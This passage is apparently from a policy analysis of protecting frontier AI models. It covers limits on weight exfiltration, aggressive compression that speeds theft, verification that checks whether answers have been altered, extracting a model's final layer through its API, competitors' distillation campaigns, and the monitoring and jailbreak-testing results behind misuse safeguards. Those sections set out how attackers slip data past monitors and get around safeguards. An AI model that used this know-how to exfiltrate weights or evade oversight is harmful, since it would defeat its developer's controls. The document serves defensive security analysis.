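A limit on outgoing data works well if the weights are much larger than the total output the developer needs to send. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer needs other controls if it doesn't hold. They suggest ways for an in-house lab to send less data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending out only summarised results. A company with millions of customers must set the limit far higher because it has to send answers to all of them. RAND's experts argued heatedly about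 such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

### Whether anything would stop the strongest attackers

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Some also insisted that weights could not be secure unless staff access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

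More evidence may not settle this soon, because the best attacks usually stay hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that has never detected a theft therefore has some evidence that its defences work against criminals, but little evidence that they work against the strongest states.

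In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues against "security doomers", his term for people who believe that AI companies cannot keep sophisticated states out, or could do so only by slowing their research so much that it would not be worth it. He accepts much of this. He agrees that attackers need to succeed only once, that a company that lost half its research speed to new security rules could not compete, and that requiring security clearances would exclude many of the non-citizens on whom American AI companies depend.

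He proposes that companies protect fewer things, but protect them better. They will probably fail to keep most of their research ideas secret, but he thinks they can protect the weights of their most capable models. Almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to those weights. He imagines data centres where several people have to approve any transfer of the weights, and equipment at both ends of every cable passes only approved kinds and amounts of data. Well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in.

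Brundage points to the private keys that keep internet communication secure. Billions of people rely on them and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them. This is a good precedent because it shows that something can be widely used and still stay secret. But a key is small enough to sit in one sealed device that performs a few fixed operations, whereas a large model runs across many machines, often in several data centres, and accepts almost any text. The size of the weights makes them harder to smuggle out, but it also gives the developer far more equipment to guard.

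He says he has yet to see an argument that protecting weights this well is impossible. The lack of such an argument is a good reason to invest in security research, but a weaker reason to believe that models on sale already have this protection. He lists confidential computing as an urgent priority because existing versions could not handle models of commercial size.

Isolating a model matters most if the truth lies somewhere between the views of the most pessimistic and most optimistic experts, so that an isolated model would survive an attack that a connected one would not. People working towards SL5 are betting on roughly that. If the most pessimistic experts are right, every developer is like the careless one in the earlier example when facing the strongest states, so selling access adds little to the risk of theft by them. If the most optimistic experts are right, SL3 is enough, and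 a company can reach it while selling access.

### What companies have now

Attack Surface AI puts the leading companies at broadly SL3, which would stop criminals and ordinary insiders but not well-resourced states. Some of Anthropic's measures are closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run on certain machines. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware limits. OpenAI has published less detail. The SL3 rating is an outsider's estimate from public documents, so it could be too high or too low.

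Anthropic also does not claim that it can stop every attacker. In May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls aimed primarily at sophisticated attackers other than states. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises a more recent statement, in which Anthropic again limits the attackers it aims to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders and state attackers who exploit previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers. It lists ten important controls, but it redacted caveats about six of them and did not say which six.

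Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, the framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that largely replace people in AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that the framework does not specify the measures for reaching each level. Google DeepMind says this is because it expects the measures to change substantially. Nevo objected in 2025 that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that SL2 would not protect those models from criminal syndicates.

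Recent lapses at Anthropic are indirect evidence about weight security. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. Attack Surface AI cites the breach and two accidental disclosures in March as signs of a low baseline. That may be too harsh a judgement of how well Anthropic guards its weights, but RAND lists both weak suppliers and configuration errors as routes to them.

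Companies mostly check their own weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows that weight security is a common element of twelve developers' published safety policies, but RAND offered its security levels as guidance, not as a compliance scheme. Even under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the secure facilities. Outsiders do run some tests. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring in-house use and found several new vulnerabilities, but this did not test how well the weights would resist theft. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot use.

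Serving customers also makes weights harder to protect. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because companies keep adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. It also expects the incentive to steal to grow as developers close off other ways of getting a model's help. Stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation reduce misuse, but they also make a stolen copy more attractive.

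Companies are trying to improve weight security. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it didn't say whether these would serve customers. In the prototype work, Anthropic focused mainly on how much isolation would reduce productivity, and less on the matching physical security. An earlier version of the plan, in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, included "green lines", or limited remote connections to the isolated network. These could eventually help serve customers, but Anthropic planned only to simulate them at very small scale.

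The most dangerous models may arrive before the strongest protection, SL5. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, while the SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says automated AI research will probably come first on the default path. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company should not adopt it unilaterally, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it.

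For now, the premise about theft is reasonable if "strong" security means stopping most criminals and ordinary insiders, but it is not established for a served model if "strong" means stopping a capable state that badly wants the weights.

### Ideas that leak even if the weights do not

A developer that keeps its weights safe can still lose the knowledge of how it made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include new model designs, better ways of preparing training data, and methods for getting better results from a finished model.

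Weights are easier to protect than many insights, mainly because they are so large. Some of the most valuable insights fit into a sentence or two. Experts at the study's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study lists 44 ways insights can leak, and its participants rated those that involve people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

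The main way to protect a company's ideas is to divide them up so that few people know all of them. At the highest security levels, that could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work even more than guarding the weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

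Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But the idea can be worth more than the weights to a rival with those resources, because the rival can use it in every model it builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a few good ideas can save a rival a great deal of hardware. A hostile state that stole such ideas could therefore build a comparable model without stealing the weights.

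Most of this risk exists whether or not a company sells access, because its researchers know the ideas either way. Access adds to the risk when it reveals ideas to outsiders. Customers can sometimes infer parts of a model's design from its answers and speed, and competitors can learn what to build from the mere existence of a new kind of product, such as the first reasoning models.

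## What can be copied through the API

An API sends information out, so a developer that sells access always reveals something about its model. Someone who has broken into the servers could send out the weights among ordinary answers. Someone with only an account could work out parts of the model's design from its answers, or distil the model by training another one on them.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

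Breaking into a server that runs a model does not immediately give an intruder a copy. The weights still have to reach the intruder's own machines, and because they are so much larger than the answers, this is slow if the developer limits outgoing data to little more than normal traffic. If the developer also inspects what goes out, the intruder has to pass the weights off as ordinary answers, and only part of the traffic can carry them. The time needed is:

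**days to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ (compression × answers sent per day × share the intruder can use)**

Compression is the factor by which the intruder can shrink the file before sending it. Suppose a model has two terabytes of weights, its servers send out two terabytes of answers a day, and an intruder can use 1% of that traffic, or 20 gigabytes. An in-house version of the same service has a hundredth of the traffic. (These figures are invented to show how the formula works.)

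| | Public API | In-house service |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent per day | 2 terabytes | 20 gigabytes |
| Time to copy the full weights | 100 days | 10,000 days |
| Time after 16-fold compression | about 6 days | 625 days |

Only the traffic differs between the two columns, so the same intruder could steal the same weights faster as the business grows and its traffic increases.

Slowing a theft helps only if the developer detects it before it is complete. If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing each day, it will almost certainly interrupt a theft that takes 100 days, but it will miss a six-day theft nearly three times in four. Compressing the weights shortens the theft, so the benefit of slowing it depends largely on how far a thief can compress them.

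### How far weights can shrink

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model still has to answer customers quickly. A thief doesn't need quick answers, so they can compress the weights much harder and then repair the damage with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They scored the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%.

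| Model | Bits per weight (originally 16) | Compression | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper's main result is the 1.6-point loss at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although the figures work out to about 14-fold. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the small one, so the comparison does not show that large models are harder to compress.

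Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. When they compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, its weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not run the compressed model, so they have no evidence of how well it would work. All these models are also small compared with a two-terabyte one. A developer would be prudent to plan for 16-fold compression of its best model, but nobody has demonstrated it at that size.

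Brown and colleagues also estimate how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assume that an intruder controls at most 200,000 of 100 million daily users and can use at most a tenth of the data sent to them. At those upper limits, with text-only answers, copying the full weights would take 6,000 days and copying a 32-fold compressed version about 190. If each user also received one image a day, the times would fall to about 118 days and 4 days. Adding half an hour of speech per user would cut them to 6 days and under 5 hours. (The printed formula multiplies by the compression ratio, which is right only if the ratio is a fraction such as 1/32; with a ratio of 16 or 32, one has to divide, as above.)

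A service that produces pictures and speech therefore needs a much looser limit than one that produces only text. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate machines from those that assemble the final output. Only the language model's text then has to leave the machines holding its weights, so the developer can apply a strict limit to that text.

They also tried to protect the weights by changing them. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use, was more promising. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, although they did not test whether someone could remove it deliberately. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it could help a developer recognise a stolen copy and work out where the breach happened.

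### Checking that answers are genuine

A developer can also reduce the share of its traffic that an intruder can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes doing this by rerunning the model on some requests. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a recorded starting value called a seed. Given the same request and seed, the same model should produce almost exactly the same answer. If an intruder has altered the original answer to carry something else, the two versions will differ.

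In this design, the developer logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated server rechecks a random sample using a trusted copy of the model. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token.

The two versions never match perfectly, since small rounding differences sometimes change which token the model picks. An intruder can try to disguise stolen data as this variation, so Rinberg and colleagues measured how much could be hidden that way. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest model, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers without being flagged, and the check had a false-alarm rate below 1%. They conclude that the check would slow a theft at least 200-fold,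 so a two-day theft would take over a year.

That comparison assumes that the intruder could otherwise use all of the outgoing traffic. In the example above, the intruder could use only 1%, so a reduction to 0.5% would only double the time needed, to 200 days for the full weights and about 12 days with compression. The proposal also assumes that the intruder does not control the checking server, the logs or the choice of answers to check, and can send data out only through the answers.

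Rinberg and colleagues left open how a developer should combine many small discrepancies into an alarm. This is hard because discrepancies are common in honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one discrepancy in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. When they set an alarm to go off at the first token that the earlier method classified as dangerous, it went off in nearly every honest test run.

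Their own monitor adds up evidence over many answers in a running score. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains discrepancies that rounding rarely causes, and otherwise stays level or falls. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm stays below 1%, however long it runs, as long as the prompts and machines stay similar to those used to calibrate it.

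The researchers tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers for each type of attack. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor caught the leak in every run, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every leak of about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers vary more, it detected none, even at 0.030 bits per token.

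Two terabytes of text is roughly 500 billion tokens. As an illustration, if every answer in the earlier example leaked 0.030 bits per token, copying the full weights would take nearly three years, or a little over two months with 16-fold compression. A real service sends far more than 250 answers, so monitoring more of them might catch some of these leaks, but it would not catch an intruder whose changes closely match the model's normal variation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a leak too slow for stealing weights can still be fast enough for stealing small secrets.

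### Working out parts of a model from its answers

Outsiders have also recovered some of a model's weights without breaking into anything. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, spent under $20 on queries to two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and recovered the final layer of both. (They recovered it up to a mathematical transformation, which is enough to reveal its structure but not the exact original numbers.)

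A language model's final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the list has only a few thousand numbers, a length called the model's width. Each score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. A table of scores from many prompts therefore has a rank no greater than the width. With enough scores, the researchers could calculate the width and then the weights, which make up the final layer.

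"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (Carlini et al., 2024) reports widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

The final layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 262 million of 65 billion (0.4%) in Meta's LLaMA 65B. Carlini and colleagues explain that existing methods for extracting complete networks worked only on much smaller and simpler ones. But their own result surprised people in the field because it showed that customers could recover any weights at all from a commercial language model.

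The method relied on information that APIs returned alongside the text, such as the probabilities the model gave to likely next tokens. After the researchers disclosed their findings, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. By August 2026, according to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, Anthropic's main API did not provide token probabilities, OpenAI did not list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and Google was phasing them out for Gemini 3. Developers limited this kind of copying by returning less information, a measure unrelated to how well they guarded their servers.

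### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Developers cannot offer an API without returning text, and distillation requires only text. Distillation is a normal technique that companies often use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute in 2026 is about competitors secretly distilling other companies' models on a large scale.

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model became a sensation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and others were using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its investments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports the memo but gives no numbers of accounts or exchanges.

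*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published the same month, gives much more detail. It accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

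The numbers then grew quickly. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. By September, the figure for Alibaba in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was more than five times as high, although the two counts cover slightly different months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
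|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one 10-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies mostly reached it through resellers that run large networks of accounts under false identities. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. SenseTime bought some of its training material from data vendors, who got it from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. An honest customer's conversation can therefore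 become a competitor's training data without the customer knowing.

The exchange counts are a poor measure of how much the companies copied. Most of Zhipu's traffic went into cleaning up answers it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as the output of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help design its training systems, which benefits a developer in a different way from distillation.

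Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other AI companies. It competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls against China. The US government has since made similar accusations, which also cover OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

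Some of the advisory's details are questionable. For example, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025.

The Chinese government denies the accusations. After US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry said the officials had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology). A foreign ministry spokesperson also rejected the September advisory and credited China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry also threatened to retaliate against any measures that use the issue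 to suppress Chinese companies (MLex, *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

The commerce ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on copying them. The short gap is weak evidence either way. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that reacts so quickly could use a new model's answers in the later stages of training soon after the model is released. But a company that can turn those answers into a competitive product so fast must also have considerable skill.

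### How much ability transfers

Distillation can clearly improve a model, but there is little public evidence of how much these campaigns improved the models trained on their data. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The US agencies say that distillation substantially shortens development and lowers its cost, and that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it took. Neither compares a model trained on the copied answers with an otherwise identical model trained without them, which is needed to separate the effect of copying from that of the companies' own research.

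Anthropic reports that its own distillation experiments produced significant improvements in areas such as coding and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it doesn't give any scores. Academic results are less impressive. Brown and colleagues reviewed earlier work and note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals. A distilled model is therefore rarely equivalent to a stolen one, though it may be good enough to matter.

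Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Its explanation is that the new model learns to reason better in general and applies this to everything else it knows. If so, filters that block dangerous topics cannot fully prevent dangerous abilities from spreading, because answers about mathematics or programming also help. Distillation does not copy the original model's safeguards, so the new developer has to add its own.

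Filters still seem to make it harder for a company to copy a specific dangerous skill. Zhipu first tried to distil the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This suggests that good safeguards protect the model that has them, but that a determined copier will move to whichever capable model is easiest to use. Fable could still be copied more generally. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

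### Copying when the weights are perfectly secure

Limits on outgoing data and checks on answers do almost nothing to stop distillation, even if they protect the weights perfectly. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced an answer of 1,000 tokens (a guess, for illustration), the total would be about 600 gigabytes over three months. The public service in the earlier example would send out about 180 terabytes in the same period. The answers would also pass a check for tampering, because the model wrote them.

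US export controls also distinguish between a model's weights and its answers. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of those controls, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model", so the controls cannot stop distillation.

Developers have to look for distillation in their customers' behaviour instead. A single request usually looks harmless, so they search for thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts. They can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, although Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the original. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that their advice would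 also let companies move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A developer that suspects the wrong customer would then be secretly selling that customer worse answers.

In the formula for the added risk of access, distillation belongs under "other harms of access". The earlier example set that term at zero, which is too low for a public API. Outsiders cannot distil an in-house model, so any harm from distillation is part of the added risk. The harm may be modest if the copiers could have learned nearly as much from another company's model, as Zhipu tried to do. It is larger when the model is much more capable than any other on sale, because the copiers have no good substitute.

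Restricting who can use a model appears to help more. Anthropic found campaigns to distil the Claude models it sells to the public, but it has not observed any attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

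## Misuse by customers

A customer who wants help with a weapon may need only a few hundred exchanges, far fewer than the more than 151 million in Alibaba's distillation campaign. Weight security cannot stop that customer, but it keeps the model behind the developer's filters, monitors and account checks. The third premise of the argument for access is that these safeguards keep misuse acceptably low.

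### Catching people instead of blocking every request

The obvious objection to external access is that users can jailbreak the model. If they can always find a way to do so, holding the only copy of the weights seems to give the developer little control. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives the best answer. The post discusses models like Claude 2 and GPT-4, which users could jailbreak into doing almost anything, and its plan does not require later models to be any harder to jailbreak.

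One scenario involves a small team of would-be bioterrorists without top experts. The team keeps getting stuck, and a model gives it the many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. Getting that advice takes at least hundreds of requests, possibly thousands. The developer can miss most of them, as long as it notices one before the team finishes.

Under the plan, the developer removes virology and similar subjects from its main model's training data. Researchers who need that knowledge can show a passport or other identification and use a separate version, at perhaps five times the price. Several different AI monitors check their requests and the model's answers, and human experts read whatever looks most suspicious. The developer permanently bans anyone the experts catch seeking help with a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model. It refers suspected bioterrorists to the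 FBI and considers suing them.

Banning accounts makes the monitors harder to evade. People usually find jailbreaks by trial and error, and someone who loses the account after a few failures cannot run many trials. The monitors also differ, and some check only part of each exchange, so an input that gets past one may not get past the rest. Teams of biologists and AI experts test these defenses by trying to get answers to about 50 varied weapons questions. The plan passes if they almost never get answers without the developer catching them.

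Redwood Research gives a worked example. Suppose the experts can afford to read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and a harmful request has only a 5% chance of being among them. If an attacker needs 100 answers, the chance of catching at least one of those requests is:

**1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%**

A system that misses 19 out of 20 harmful requests would therefore catch all but about one attacker in 170.

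### What the 99.4% depends on

The result depends heavily on how many requests the attacker needs. Redwood Research acknowledges that a model might be very helpful in only 1 to 30 answers, for example by having one excellent idea or pointing to the ideal source. It doubts that this would help much with a biological weapon, but it was writing about much weaker models. The table keeps the 5% catch rate and varies the number of requests. (Only the 100-request case is Redwood Research's. The others are illustrations.)

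| Requests needed | Attempts caught | Chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds | Catch rate per request needed to stop 99.4% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | About 70% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | Almost 100% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost 100% | 40% |

Even in the original example, one of 200 attackers would probably get through. Redwood Research anticipated this and replies that the developer can respond as cases appear. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the model, the developer should either close the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

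This is a good reply when attackers need 100 requests. If attackers come one after another and the developer closes the service at the fourth catch, the chance that anyone succeeds before then is about 2%. If they need 10 requests, the same rule is nearly useless, because successes are more common than catches and the chance that someone succeeds before the fourth catch is 97%. The rule also works less well if many people try at once, or if the developer takes weeks to act on what its monitors flag.

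The calculation treats each request as an independent 5% chance of getting caught. But misses are probably concentrated among certain attackers, because someone who finds a way of asking that every monitor overlooks can keep using it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one attacker in ten has such a method and the developer catches 5.6% of everyone else's requests, so that the average is still 5%. About 10% of attempts now succeed, 17 times as many as before. Varied monitors and secret details make such methods harder to find, but attackers can practise elsewhere. For this reason, Redwood Research would let its own test teams rehearse on open-weight models and other companies' APIs.

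At a 5% catch rate, a user gets an average of 19 answers before the first catch and keeps them after being banned. A user who could open a new account after every ban would need only about six accounts to collect 100 answers. The plan therefore relies on identity checks and the threat of prosecution to keep banned users from returning.

The experts also have to recognise harmful requests. If, again for illustration, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, the experts will read about 10,000 requests, and only five of those will be harmful. The 99.4% figure depends on their recognising all five, even though legitimate biology requests can look very similar to harmful ones.

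Developers have adopted parts of this plan, such as layered monitors and sending suspicious requests to a weaker model, but they have not restricted biological knowledge to a small group of identified users. GPT-6 Astra outscored virologists on hard laboratory questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces the model's release to all ChatGPT users on the Plus plan or above, and through OpenAI's API and the Microsoft and Amazon clouds.

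### Why cybersecurity is different

Redwood Research expected that monitoring for cybercrime could be less reliable than monitoring for bioterrorism. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model would do harm mainly by making their work cheaper, and the damage would grow with the amount of use. It guessed that the damage might stay below $100 million if at most 100,000 harmful requests got through in total. A developer could miss many harmful requests and still stay within that limit, and its experts might need to read only the most suspicious 0.01% of requests.

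In other ways, cyber misuse is harder to control. A developer can't easily move hacking skills into a separate service, so it has to monitor its main API, where identity checks may be impractical. Lawful security work also looks much like an attack, so strict filters that protect the public also deny help to people trying to fix software.

Redwood Research's argument about volume assumed that models would not be massively superhuman hackers. That assumption looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can break into a widely used browser largely on its own. A single working attack on popular software could do more damage than thousands of routine requests. The number of requests is also less informative when one instruction can start hours of work by a team of agents. This activity gives monitors more to examine, but they may have little time. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, criminals using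 Claude went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, too quickly for a human review the next morning to stop them.

### How safeguards perform in tests

Models have become harder to jailbreak since Redwood Research wrote its plan. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, found that for some kinds of malicious request, one leading model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. But the Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

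Several hours is a small part of a weapons project that takes months. The Institute was also looking for universal jailbreaks, which can be reused, so an attacker needs to find only one, and anyone who learns of a working jailbreak doesn't need to search at all. The improvement helps most against amateurs who could not find a jailbreak themselves, provided that developers quickly fix the ones that circulate.

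More capable models are not automatically better protected against jailbreaks. Capability scores account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher who has tested most leading developers' safeguards. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort and money companies put into their defences.

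The largest public comparison comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. They tried these attacks on four leading models, starting with a few harmful requests and moving on to more if an attack did well. The full set of 360 requests was split equally among biology, chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the minimum cost for the two models that nobody broke.

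| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Grok and Gemini may be even easier to jailbreak than these numbers suggest. When the researchers checked 600 results by hand, they found that their automatic grader had missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks.

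The zeros are encouraging, but they apply only to fixed attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the model responds. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. On the other hand, the researchers scored only the models' answers, so the results don't account for the chance that an attacker would lose the account before finishing.

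Sustained work does seem to improve safeguards. In 2025, FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those covering chemical and biological weapons, and helped OpenAI and Anthropic reduce them (*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, 2025). Timm and colleagues credit the strong results of 2026 to more than a year of improvements to layered defences. Other developers could copy much of this because the methods are public, but some haven't. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that attackers with little skill could bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time.

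As with distillation, if one company blocks an attacker, the attacker can try another. A careful developer's safeguards therefore do the most good when no rival's model is nearly as capable.

Jailbreaking a weaker model often makes its answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that in tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, the small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. The loss shrank as the models became more capable, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost none. A developer should therefore assume that anyone who gets past the safeguards of a highly capable model gets nearly its full ability.

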